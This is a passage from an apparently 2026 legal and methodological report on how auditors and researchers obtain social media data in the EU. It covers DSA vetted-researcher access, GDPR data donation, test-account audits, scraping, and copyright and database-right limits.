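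The platform's legal basis for sharing personal data is its obligation to comply with the reasoned request. According to the delegated regulation's recitals, the regulation also meets the conditions of the exception for substantial public interest in Article 9(2)(g) GDPR. A platform would therefore struggle to argue that the GDPR prevents it from complying. Researchers have less certainty, because data protection authorities can still investigate their use of the data after a coordinator has approved the project.

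It is less clear who the controller is. The delegated regulation specifies this only for the portal, where each coordinator is a separate controller and the Commission processes data on the coordinators' behalf. For the research data, the ordinary definition applies. Since the university decides what to study and how, it would probably be the controller of the analysis even if the data never left the platform's servers. The university and the platform might still disagree about who was responsible if something went wrong on those servers, so they should settle this in a contract beforehand.

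The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) have no section on Article 40, although they were an obvious place to clarify the matter. The final version, which the board adopted on 17 September 2026, has sections on recommender systems, advertising, the protection of minors and systemic risks. The guidelines also advise authorities to consult each other when one examines compliance with a law that the other supervises, which may still be relevant here. The delegated regulation allows but does not require coordinators to consult data protection authorities about an application, and this advice arguably gives them a reason to do so when the application involves 40,000 children.

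The team would also need the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires for sensitive data on this scale. The delegated regulation cites such an assessment as one way for applicants to show that they have assessed the risks. The risks here would include re-identification, for instance by a classmate who knew which videos a teenager had liked.

### Working in a secure environment

The coordinator could let the team download the data or require it to use a secure processing environment. It seems almost certain to require the secure environment for individual histories of children's exposure to self-harm content. The researchers would log in, run their analysis there and take away only their results.

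The platform or a third party can run the environment. The coordinator must require documents showing that the operator:

- limits the risk that anyone reads, copies, changes or removes data without authority;
- gives each researcher a personal login that opens only the data in the reasoned request;
- keeps logs that identify who accessed the data;
- provides sufficient computing power for the project;
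- monitors whether these measures work.

When the platform is the operator, it can see every query in the access logs. It could then work out which results its auditors are pursuing and prepare a response before they publish. A third-party operator would avoid this if it kept the logs confidential, but the delegated regulation does not state who pays for a third-party operator.

Researchers should have more freedom in these environments than they do in Meta's and TikTok's existing tools. The delegated regulation bars platforms from setting their own rules on storage, refreshing or deletion, or restricting standard analytical tools, in ways that could hinder the research. Any such limits must be in the reasoned request. The recitals also support combining the data with other sources, which the team might want to do with a survey of teenagers' wellbeing.

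According to Coimisiún na Meán, researchers need a new application to add someone to the team after the reasoned request, to get more time, or to use the data for a second project. A three-year doctoral project could easily need all three changes. The coordinator can also end access early if it finds that the researchers no longer meet the conditions, after giving them a chance to respond.

When the team has finished, it must publish its results free of charge, while respecting users' data protection rights. It may publish the estimated effect, but can't show the underlying data to a journal's peer reviewers. Reviewers could check the method and the code, but would have to trust that the code produced the reported numbers. Goanta and Iamnitchi think that research on very sensitive data may need new forms of peer review. A second vetted team could repeat the analysis, but would need to submit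 its own application.

### No approvals by September 2026

Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media and focused on risks such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. Forty-nine appears to be the latest published total. It is small for the whole EU, about a third of the number of applications for public data that X alone received in the last weeks of 2023.

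None of the applications had succeeded by 16 September, when Weller spoke at a conference in Hamburg. Bruns reports from her talk that coordinators review applications very closely and go through several rounds with researchers before considering approval. Without a reasoned request, no platform had to hand over data under Article 40(4), so this route has produced no findings yet.

The 80-working-day deadline for an application filed on 19 May would have passed about a week before Weller's talk. By then, the coordinators should have decided all 49 applications or told the researchers why they needed more time. The number of refusals is unknown because the portal publishes overviews of reasoned requests but not of rejected applications. The refusal that Goanta and Iamnitchi describe is public only because they wrote about it.

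Secrecy about refusals makes it hard to tell why applications fail. Better guidance would solve much of the problem if most refusals were for missing documents, but it would not help if coordinators were refusing well-prepared projects because the data seemed too sensitive. Researchers would then have reason to object. Coordinators could publish anonymised summaries of their reasons so that later applicants do not repeat the same mistakes.

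The Commission used the May roundtable with the platforms and a group of coordinators to prepare for the first reasoned requests. The platforms said they were willing to cooperate, and the coordinators were writing more guidance. The Commission promised to monitor the platforms closely and pointed to its fine against X over public data. It has little to enforce under Article 40(4) until a coordinator issues a request.

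### The dispute over "data"

Researchers have to describe data they have never seen. The German team can guess that the platform logs the position of every video, but may not know what the field is called, how long the company keeps the data or whether it covers videos the user scrolled past in half a second.

The Commission's remedies are the catalogues, a contact point at every platform and published overviews of earlier requests. The overviews could become the most useful, because they will show what other teams have obtained. But they don't exist until coordinators approve requests, so the first applicants won't have them.

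What counts as data is unsettled. Annabell points out that neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation defines "data", except in the phrase "personal data", which has its GDPR meaning. She examined ten responses to the Commission's consultation on the draft regulation, covering 15 of the 25 services designated at the time. Booking.com and Amazon wanted data to mean only raw quantitative datasets. X objected to giving access to raw data. Meta argued that companies should not have to create new data, such as by building new logging systems, and questioned whether researchers were competent to handle the data they received.

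Under the definition that Booking.com and Amazon preferred, the self-harm team could get a table of exposures but not the internal report on what the A/B test found. Researchers could not get moderation guidelines either. Annabell fears that this view of data will become the default and marginalise qualitative research. The final regulation is broader, as its examples include changelogs, archives and data on moderation processes. However, these examples are in a recital, which helps to interpret the law but does not bind platforms by itself.

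Meta's objection has more support in the text, because a platform can ask for an amendment if the requested data do not exist. But the video platform might keep users' ages in one database and its exposure logs in another. The team could not compare teenagers with adults unless the two were joined, which might take an engineer an afternoon. Meta could call the joined table new data, while researchers would call it existing data in a usable form. The researchers' reading seems more sensible, since a company could otherwise defeat many requests by the way it organised its databases, but the delegated regulation doesn't address the question.

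Some platforms told the Commission that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers would handle them negligently. According to Bruns, Weller replied that the same companies regularly sell these data. This argument is less convincing for a child's viewing history than for public posts, but the sensitivity of such data justifies requiring secure environments rather than refusing access. Goanta and Iamnitchi, who have more reason than most to complain, accept that data this sensitive require strict safeguards.

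The unclear meaning of "systemic risk" is another obstacle. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* notes that access depends entirely on this concept, and that scholars have written doctoral theses about what it means. The self-harm project fits easily because the DSA's list of systemic risks includes harm to minors and to mental wellbeing. A team whose topic was less obviously linked to the list would have to argue its case to a regulator with few precedents to follow.

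### Workload and money

Most very large platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so most applications go to the Irish regulator. It must assess each project's science, security and data protection, settle disputes with the platforms, and supervise the researchers after they receive the data. Coordinators in other countries can make initial assessments, but Matheson describes these as only a preliminary view, which the Irish regulator follows with its own full assessment. Goanta and Iamnitchi therefore urge researchers not to submit half-prepared applications, which lengthen the queue for everyone.

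Preparing a good application is expensive because it takes time from lawyers, security staff and data protection officers, few of whom know Article 40 well. If two universities apply together, they also need contracts on security standards and liability for a breach. The delegated regulation requires researchers to disclose their funding but does not fund them. GESIS has begun to advise applicants, which should help, but large universities with their own legal departments will still find it much easier to apply than small institutes or NGOs.

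## Data obtained through users: access rights, portability and donation

The GDPR entitles users to a copy of the data that a platform holds about them. Users can donate that copy to researchers, who can then see what the platform showed real people without needing approval from the platform or a Digital Services Coordinator. Researchers can use data donation to study platforms that are not very large and questions that do not concern systemic risks. But they get data only from people who volunteer, and only what the platform included in the file.

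### Three rights to one's own data

Under Article 15 GDPR, anyone can ask a controller whether it processes data about them and get a free copy of that data. The controller has a month to answer, or up to three if the request is complex. The right covers inferences as well as facts. If Ana asked for her data, she would be entitled to the platform's record of the posts it had shown her, and to any label that marked her as female or as uninterested in engineering. She would not be entitled to the ranking weights, which are not about her. The platform may also withhold details if disclosing them would harm other people's rights or expose trade secrets.

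Article 15 also entitles users to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a woman who had been refused a phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data. One advert's place in a feed is unlikely to be significant enough, but the allocation of work can be. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, describes how six Uber drivers asked for their data and for information about how the company matched, priced and rated them. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber and a rival, Ola, to disclose specified data and explain some of their automated systems.

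The right to portability in Article 20 is narrower, but its output is easier to analyse. It covers data that users have provided and that the platform processes by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract. European data protection authorities count recorded activity, such as a search history, as "provided", but not the platform's inferences. The file must be in a structured, machine-readable format, and users can have it sent directly to another controller, such as a university, where technically feasible.

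The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, goes further for companies the European Commission designates as gatekeepers. Article 6(9) requires them to give users, and third parties the users authorise, continuous and real-time access to data that the users provide or generate. Ana could authorise a university once and let it follow her viewing for six months. The designated services include TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and Facebook, but the Commission decided in October 2024 not to designate X.

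| Right | Data covered | Main gap for an audit | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access, Article 15 GDPR | All personal data about the user, including inferences | Ranking weights and other users' data | Normally within a month |
| Portability, Article 20 GDPR | Data the user provided, including recorded activity | Inferences | Normally within a month |
| Portability, Article 6(9) Digital Markets Act | Data the user provided or generated on a designated service | Probably inferences; services not designated | Continuous |

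Most donors use the download tool in the platform's settings, which may return less data than a full answer to a request under Article 15 of the GDPR. TikTok's file lists the videos a user has watched, each with a time and a link. Because TikTok shows one video at a time, the list also gives the order in which the user saw them. It does not show whether a video came from the For You feed, a search or a friend's message. Files from platforms with scrolling feeds are often less useful, because a list of posts a user liked would reveal nothing about an advert the user never reached.

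### A donation study step by step

Suppose a university team wants to know what share of the videos that TikTok shows to adults promote self-harm or extreme dieting.

Researchers collecting donated data first recruit participants, through a survey company's panel or adverts, and decide what to pay them. *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (2025) reproduces one appeal, which invited X users to donate their complete archive and promised $1.10 to everyone who finished the study, whether or not they donated. Paying everyone the same avoids putting pressure on people who need the money, but nobody is paid for the extra trouble of donating.

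The participants then request their files, and they may give up at any step. They have to find the right menu, choose the right kinds of data and pick a format that software can read. The platform may take minutes or days to prepare the file, so many participants have to come back later to download it.

Next, participants open the file on the study's website. A tool such as Port, which Dutch researchers developed, filters the file in the participant's own browser, so the full file never leaves the computer. In this study, the tool would keep the links and viewing times and discard messages, contacts and searches.

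The participants see what remains and decide whether to donate it. Since viewing histories can reveal a person's health and political views, the team would normally ask for explicit consent. The team must explain who will use the data and for what, and participants must be able to refuse or later withdraw. Some tools let people delete individual entries before they donate. This gives them more control, but the deleted entries may well include the videos the team is looking for.

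Finally, participants upload the filtered data under a random code, which the team can link to their answers in a survey about age, gender or wellbeing. The file contains only links, so the team must find out what was in each video. Some videos will no longer be available, as was the case for about one in ten in the AI Forensics study of donated TikTok histories. The team should report these separately, because leaving them out could introduce survivorship bias.

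### Recording the feed on the screen

Researchers can also ask volunteers to install a browser extension that reads each page as it loads. It can save every post in order, including those the user scrolled past, and record which ones were labelled as adverts. If Ana had used one, it would have shown how far she scrolled and whether the apprenticeship advert appeared before she stopped. Some extensions can also reorder a feed, which lets researchers run experiments.

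Browser extensions have drawbacks that downloaded files do not. They can break when the platform changes its code, and they miss activity in phone apps. People may also behave differently when they know that software is recording them, whereas a downloaded file includes months of activity from before they heard of the study.

Phone apps can fill part of the gap by taking screenshots. Stanford University's Screenomics project takes one every five seconds while the phone is in use. The screenshots cover every app, but they also include bank balances and private messages, so this method needs much stricter controls than an extension that works on a single website.

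Consent duties are also heavier for extensions. Under the EU's ePrivacy Directive, researchers generally need consent to read information from someone's device, in addition to a legal basis under the GDPR. They must also explain the processing before it starts. An extension that runs for months should have a visible way to pause it, because participants may forget it is running.

### Facebook's disputes with researchers in 2021

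Facebook objected to two projects of this kind, and both times it cited the privacy of people who had not volunteered.

The Ad Observatory at New York University studied political advertising using an extension, Ad Observer, that about 16,000 volunteers installed. The extension copied the adverts they saw on Facebook and the company's explanation of why they were shown each one. In October 2020 Facebook demanded that the project stop. On 3 August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts, including those of Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, which also cut off their access to its advertising library and CrowdTangle.

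Facebook said the extension had collected data about users without their consent, and that a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Facebook to act. The researchers replied that these "users" were advertisers, whose names appear on their adverts anyway. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about friends. Two days after the ban, an FTC official wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

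AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin, started its Instagram project in March 2020. About 1,500 volunteers installed an add-on that recorded their feeds, so the team could compare what selected accounts posted with what Instagram showed their followers. In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the add-on broke Facebook's ban on automated collection and violated the GDPR by gathering other people's data. AlgorithmWatch answered that it collected only what Instagram had shown its volunteers. It ended the project in July and deleted the data because it feared a lawsuit it could not afford. Facebook denied threatening to sue.

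No court ruled on either dispute. Facebook's privacy argument was weak against Ad Observer, since advertisers pay to be seen. It was stronger against AlgorithmWatch, because a feed contains posts by ordinary people, some with private accounts. The European Commission's decision against X should make it harder for very large platforms to rely on a blanket ban in their terms, at least where eligible researchers collect public posts. The decision doesn't settle whether a volunteer may share a friend's private post.

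### Other people in the file

A complete archive can contain years of private messages. If Ana donates hers to a university, the university also receives the messages Ben sent her and the names of everyone in her contacts. Ana can consent only for herself, but the university becomes the controller of Ben's data too, so it needs a separate legal basis to process it, and an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR if he has mentioned an illness.

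*Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026), which describes a data donation system called CANDOR, argues that even when a person has a right to their archive, researchers must still limit the exposure of that person and of third parties. It recommends explicit decisions about local processing, transfer, storage, access and retention.

The simplest safeguard is to discard messages and contacts before upload. The X appeal quoted above instead asked for the whole archive. If a study needs to know which accounts people follow, the program can replace each account name with a code. The coding must use a secret key, because otherwise anyone could run a list of known account names through the same formula and match the results.

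Filtering donated data does not remove all information about other people. A feed of only public posts still includes information about their authors, and data from a shared tablet can cover the whole family's viewing. Researchers could ask donors whether anyone else uses the account, which would also help them avoid attributing other people's viewing to the donor.

### Who donates

People who donate their data differ from other users. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* cites several studies in which willingness to share data varied systematically between participants. People who trusted researchers were more willing to donate and more likely to succeed in doing so. In a study of four platforms, donation rates and their predictors differed between platforms, and TikTok users were less likely to complete a donation than users of YouTube, Facebook or Instagram.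 A comparison of donated TikTok and YouTube feeds could therefore reflect differences between the donors as well as between the algorithms.

Participation falls even further when volunteers have to complete active tasks. In a study Mozilla published in 2021 using RegretsReporter, its extension for reporting unwelcome YouTube recommendations, only 1,662 of 37,380 volunteers (about 4%) submitted a report. Such reports can show that YouTube recommends certain videos, but not how often, because volunteers choose what to report.

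Bias of this kind can be as large as the effect researchers want to measure. Suppose that harmful videos make up 11% of the feed for a tenth of users and 1% for everyone else, for an average of 2%. If the first group is half as likely as other users to donate, it will supply about one donor in nineteen, and the estimate will fall to 1.5%. Recruiting more donors in the same way would not correct this. Researchers can give more weight to groups that rarely donate, but only if they know which characteristics matter and have measured them.

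The files also introduce errors. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* points out that platforms create archives to satisfy users' access rights, not to serve as research instruments. Researchers have called for more stable export tools. If a platform renames a field in the middle of a study, a program that searches for the old name may find nothing and record that the participant watched no videos. If an archive covers only recent weeks, two donors who request their files a month apart will supply data from different periods. A team can catch some of these errors by donating its own files first and comparing them with screen recordings.

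### How many donors are enough

Suppose the university team expects about 2% of videos to be harmful and wants its estimate to be within half a percentage point of the true share, with 95% confidence. For independent observations, the number needed is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d² = 3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005² ≈ 3,012

Here *p* is the expected share and *d* is the margin of error. But 3,000 videos from 30 people are not independent observations. Someone who has watched one video about extreme dieting is likely to get more, so 100 videos from her feed provide less information than one video each from 100 people. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample by a design effect:

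design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

In this formula, *m* is the number of videos per donor, and ρ measures how alike one donor's videos are, from 0 (no more alike than videos from different donors) to 1 (all the same). If ρ is 0.05 and each donor supplies 100 videos, the design effect is 5.95. The team then needs about 18,000 videos from 180 donors. With only 30 donors, its margin of error would be about 1.2 percentage points, too wide to be of much use when the expected share is 2%.

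Collecting more videos from each donor barely reduces the number of donors needed. With 1,000 videos each, the team would still need 154 donors, and no quantity of videos would bring the number below 151. If harmful videos are concentrated among fewer people and ρ is 0.2, the minimum rises to about 600. If one in ten people invited completes a donation, the team would have to invite 6,000 people to get 600 donors.

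The size of a donated dataset can therefore be misleading. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou et al., 2024) draws on 9.2 million video views from 347 users. If ρ were 0.05 and every donor had supplied the same number of views, the dataset would provide about as much information for estimating an overall share as 7,000 independent observations. It is far more informative about how each person's feed changes over time, because each donor serves as their own comparison.

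Comparing groups takes even more people. To estimate the difference between women and men to within half a point, the team would need twice as many observations in each group, so four times as many in total. Shared collections could spread the work of collecting this data. *Beyond access* (To, Hook and Galabo, 2026) describes the UK's Smart Data Donation Service, which is building a secure store of donated data that many researchers could use.

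### Asking for data for another purpose

A donor's reason for requesting her file makes little difference under current law, even though contributing to a study is arguably not a data-protection purpose. In *FT v DW* (2023), a German patient who suspected malpractice wanted his dental records, and the dentist wanted him to pay for them. The Court of Justice held that patients are entitled to a free first copy even if their reason has nothing to do with data protection.

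The court considered abuse of the right of access in *Brillen Rottler* on 19 March 2026. According to a note on Mondaq, a man had signed up for a German optician's newsletter and requested his data 13 days later, and the optician refused. *When does a first DSAR become excessive*, also on Mondaq, explains that a controller can refuse even a first request as excessive, but only in exceptional cases and only if it proves abusive intent. Relevant evidence includes a pattern of requests to many companies followed by claims for compensation. Someone who openly requests one file to give to a university does not fit this pattern.

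The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would give platforms a stronger argument for refusing access requests made to donate data. It would let controllers refuse or charge for a request if a person abuses the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The controller would have to prove only reasonable grounds for believing that the request was excessive. A recital would treat overly broad requests as excessive. Donors would find it hard to make narrower requests, because neither they nor the researchers know exactly what data the platform holds.

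A law firm's note on Mondaq calls the practical effect speculative, because a refusal would still require an "abuse". That is a fair reading of the text, but a platform that wrongly refuses a request loses little at first, and a volunteer who has to complain to an authority will probably drop out of the study.

EDRi (2026) objects that the change would weaken a central tool for uncovering discrimination and profiling. In a study for the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposal to four past cases of data abuse at work, including those of the Uber and Ola drivers. Turki reports that they concluded similar claims could become harder to win, because an employer could argue that the worker was only gathering evidence for a dispute.

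The privacy group noyb argues that the real problem is companies' failure to answer requests. Its *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026) reports that, of the access requests noyb sent over eight years, only 16.5% received a satisfactory reply, 53.7% received an incomplete one, and almost 30% received none. noyb brings legal complaints against companies, so its requests are not a random sample, and the figures do not measure how many requests are abusive. Still, they suggest that teams relying on written requests rather than a download button may get incomplete replies or none.

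The Commission's version would mainly threaten auditors' access to the inferences platforms make about their users. The new ground for refusal applies only to requests under Article 15, so researchers could still receive viewing histories through the portability rights in Article 20 or the Digital Markets Act. Of these three rights, however, only Article 15 clearly covers inferences.

The EU's data protection authorities want to narrow the change. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, their opinion welcomes a clearer definition of abuse but would base it on abusive intention instead of the purpose of the request, because the GDPR also protects other fundamental rights. The member states take the same approach in a draft in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) of 22 June. It would let controllers refuse requests if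 they can demonstrate an abusive intention, such as making a request solely to obtain compensation or to harm the controller. The draft also appears to drop the sentence about overly broad requests. Unlike the Commission's text, it would apply to every right, including portability, but it should still allow ordinary donations.

The position the member states adopted on 21 October may differ from the June draft. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports late changes concerning trade secrets and the burden on small companies. In Parliament, the committees' joint draft largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards for people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Until the institutions agree on a text, a platform that wants to refuse a donor's request has to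 meet the test in *Brillen Rottler*.

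## Collecting data without the platform's help: scraping and test accounts

Researchers who scrape a platform or run test accounts don't need the company's approval or volunteers. They can also change one thing about an account and see how its feed changes, which no research interface or donated file allows. But they take on legal risks that the other routes mostly avoid, and the feeds they record are shown to test accounts rather than real users.

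### Scraping public pages

A scraper is a program that opens web pages and saves the parts a researcher wants. For a study of apprenticeship posts, it might search a platform every hour and store each post's text, author, time and number of likes. Because it returns every hour, it can record when a post disappears, which avoids much of the survivorship bias of research interfaces.

Scraping without an account is enough to study a ranking that is the same for everyone. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) collected Reddit's r/popular feed for 11 months without any test accounts, because the feed is open to all. To collect a personalised feed, the scraper has to log in to an account, and the platform then personalises the feed for that account.

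### A test-account audit step by step

Computer scientists call test accounts sock puppets. Suppose a university team wants to know whether a platform shows apprenticeship adverts to men more often than to women. It creates pairs of accounts that are identical, including a stated age of 19, except for declared gender. A program then opens both feeds in the same minute, scrolls to the hundredth item at the same speed without clicking anything, and saves every item with its position. If one account ran in the morning and the other in the evening, new posts and adverts could explain any difference between the feeds.

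Everything else about the accounts has to match too. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) gave its accounts home internet addresses in the United States, set their language and time zone to match, and checked that the browser did not leak their true location. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), a study of YouTube, used computers physically in Kyrgyzstan and ran each account once, in an isolated browser, so that nothing carried over from an earlier session.

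Two identical accounts will still get different feeds, because platforms run A/B tests and try out new posts on a few users at a time. The team therefore needs some pairs that match in gender as well. Say it counts how many of the first 100 posts in one feed are missing from the other, and finds an average of 46 for a man and a woman, 41 for two men and 39 for two women:

effect of gender = 46 − (41 + 39) / 2 = 6 posts in 100

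Without the identical pairs, the team might have blamed gender for all 46.

One pair of accounts proves very little. If gender made no difference, the man's account would get more apprenticeship adverts in about half the pairs, leaving ties aside. The probability that *n* independent pairs would all favour the same gender by chance is:

p = 2 × (1/2)ⁿ

That is 6.3% for five pairs and 3.1% for six. A perfectly consistent result therefore needs at least six pairs to fall below the customary 5% threshold, and real results, which are seldom so consistent, usually need more.

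Many audits use test accounts that react to what they see, because accounts that never click reveal little about a system that learns from clicks. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) uses a language model to choose the reactions, based on personas that the researchers drew from survey data. The model may not react as such a person would, but the study compares results within the same persona, so a bias that affects every run equally cancels out. This works less well once two feeds have diverged, because the model is then reacting to different posts and its errors may differ too.

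### Why the results may not hold for real users

Researchers know everything a test account has done, which helps them catch false statements by the platform. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which TikTok put the explanation "You commented on similar videos" on 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

A test account's history is usually only hours or days long, whereas a real 19-year-old woman may have years of viewing history. The effect of gender could shrink as the platform collects more data about her, or grow if her behaviour fits a pattern the model associates with women. Researchers can use test accounts to measure how the system responds to a particular input, but they need other data to find out how many people provide that input.

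The platform may also respond differently to a script than to a person. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reran earlier test-account studies after three years and got substantially different results. Data obtained under the GDPR suggested that in some set-ups TikTok's recommender had not used the accounts' deliberate actions. Following someone through the web version did not seem to work even for accounts that weren't bots. An auditor who missed this could conclude that following has no effect on the feed, when the platform had never registered the follow.

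Small decisions by the auditors can also change the result. Solarova and colleagues list account settings and session length among them. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026), an audit of restaurant recommendations by AI systems, reports that its first analysis found that a listing with an outside data provider raised the odds of a recommendation by 70%. The effect disappeared after the researchers corrected errors in how they had matched restaurants' names. They had registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before the main collection began, which makes it harder to choose the set-up that gives the most striking result. Publishing the code also lets others repeat the audit after the platform changes.

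### Terms of service

Platforms' terms commonly forbid both automated collection and accounts under false identities. Terms bind only people who have accepted them, which someone who opens a public page without logging in arguably has not done. A team that creates test accounts, however, agrees to the terms each time it registers one.

If the team breaks the terms, the platform can close its accounts and sue for an injunction or damages. To get damages, the platform would normally have to prove a loss, which would be difficult if the team ran only a few accounts with little activity. But the cost of a lawsuit can be enough to deter researchers, as it was when AlgorithmWatch ended its Instagram project.

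EU law limits what a platform's terms of service can forbid. The Commission has found that X could not ban scraping by researchers eligible under Article 40(12) DSA, and copyright law makes some bans on copying unenforceable. Neither limit clearly applies to bans on false identities.

### Copyright and the mining exceptions

Users own the copyright in most of the photos and videos they post, and in texts that are original enough, so saving a copy normally requires permission. A list of which post appeared in which position contains none of this material, so a team that stores only links and positions faces little copyright risk. But the team would need copies of the adverts to sort them by subject with software.

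*Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) provides two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as "any automated analytical technique" for generating information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Counting apprenticeship adverts by gender fits that definition.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
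| Purpose | Scientific research | Any |
| Access to the material | Must be lawful | Must be lawful |
| Opt-out by rightsholders | Impossible | Possible, and for online content it should be machine-readable |
| Contract terms against mining | Unenforceable | The directive does not override them |
| Keeping copies | Securely, for research, including checking results | For as long as the mining requires |

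A research organisation is a university, institute or other body whose main goal is scientific research, or teaching that includes research. It must either be non-profit, reinvest its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. It does not qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. An NGO that mainly campaigns would probably have to rely on Article 4 or work with a university.

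"Lawful access" includes access under a subscription or licence and, according to recital 14, content that is freely available online. That should cover posts that anyone can open without logging in. Posts behind a login are a harder case because the team's access depends on a contract it made under an invented name, and the platform could argue that such access was never lawful. Szkalej argues in *The Paradox of Lawful Text and Data Mining?* (2025) that the lawful-access condition can restrict research or even make the exception unusable.

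Article 7 makes any contract term contrary to Article 3 unenforceable. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The New Copyright Directive* notes that rightsholders therefore cannot use the lawful access requirement to rule out research mining in their terms. A university may ignore a clause against scraping to the extent that it would prevent such mining, but a clause against false names probably remains enforceable because it isn't about copying.

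Article 4 gives an NGO much less security, because a valid opt-out removes the exception, and the NGO then needs permission to copy under ordinary copyright law. The usual way to opt out is robots.txt, a file that lists the pages on a website that automated visitors should not open.

#### The LAION case

The leading dispute over both exceptions concerns LAION, a German non-profit. In 2021 it downloaded billions of pictures from the web, used software to check whether the captions matched the pictures, and published a dataset of 5.85 billion links with descriptions. Photographer Robert Kneschke sued because one of the pictures was his. It came from the website of a photo agency that prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like", according to the court press release that CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) reproduces in English.

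Hamburg's higher regional court ruled for LAION on 10 December 2025, under both exceptions. It held that comparing a picture with its caption counts as mining, regardless of how the dataset is later used. On that reasoning, software that labels adverts by subject would also be mining. The court accepted LAION as a research organisation even though companies use its dataset and some of its members work for Google and other technology firms. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* explains that Kneschke had not proved that any company had decisive influence over LAION. This should reassure universities that accept computing power or small payments from industry.

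The agency's opt-out failed because it was in ordinary prose, which the court did not consider machine-readable with the technology of 2021. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* adds that the opt-out banned scraping and caching without mentioning data mining, so a program would have had to interpret the wording. Language models can now read such a sentence easily, so a plain-language ban may be effective against an NGO that scrapes today.

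The court also let Kneschke rely on an opt-out his agency had declared, even though the agency was only a licensee. Platforms are licensees of their users' posts, so by the same logic a platform's opt-out could cover millions of photos it doesn't own.

Kneschke has appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which heard the case on 3 September 2026. His lawyer argued that mining requires analysing large amounts of data and that LAION had compared one picture with one caption at a time, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. Preiss's *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (2026) reported that the judges were poised to refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice, including some on the research exception. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date of their decision.

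#### The Advocate General's opinion

In a related case before the Court of Justice of the EU, Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news sites, is suing Google over its Gemini chatbot. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he regards access as unlawful if someone bypasses effective technical barriers, such as a paywall, to get it. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that he accepts robots.txt as a valid opt-out, and also terms of service if current crawlers can read them reliably.

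Szpunar's opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (2026) does not bind the court, and he calls some of his views on AI training provisional. If the court adopts his account of access for both exceptions, researchers could scrape open pages but would risk losing even the Article 3 exception if they circumvented a block. Article 7 limits the legal protection of technical locks that prevent research mining, but it does not give researchers a right to break those locks themselves.

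#### A possible research exception

Researchers also use protected works in ways other than text and data mining, and the rules for those uses vary between member states. In 2026, the Commission consulted on reforming EU copyright law and raised the possibility of a harmonised research exception. Its survey on the existing directive ran until 14 June and its call for evidence until 25 June. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Europe's next copyright reform moves a step closer to reality* expected no clear sign of the Commission's plans until late 2026 or 2027, and criticised the survey for having no questions on Article 7.

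LIBER, the association of European research libraries, wants a broad, mandatory exception that works across borders. ALLEA (2026), the federation of European academies, asks the EU at least to preserve Article 3 and not to confuse data mining for research with training generative AI. ALLEA's concern is understandable, since most of the pressure for reform comes from rightsholders who object to AI training. Senftleben, Szkalej and colleagues, in *Towards a European Research Freedom Act*, propose an open-ended exemption and clearer criteria for lawful access. The criteria may matter more to auditors, because a broader exception would be of little use if access through a test account were unlawful.

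### The database right

A company that invests substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database can stop others from extracting a substantial part of it, even if none of the contents are protected by copyright. It can also stop repeated, systematic extraction of small parts, which is how scrapers generally work. The right lasts 15 years from the database's completion, and a substantial new investment can start a new term.

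Platforms would find the database right hard to enforce against an audit. In *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (2004), the Court of Justice held that only investment in finding and assembling existing data counts, not investment in creating new data. A platform's log of what it showed to whom looks like data it created. In *CV-Online Latvia* (2021), a case about a search engine for job adverts, the court added that extraction infringes the right only if it threatens the company's chance of recouping its investment. An audit that publishes percentages is unlikely to do that. Articles 3 and 4 also make exceptions to the right for text and data mining.

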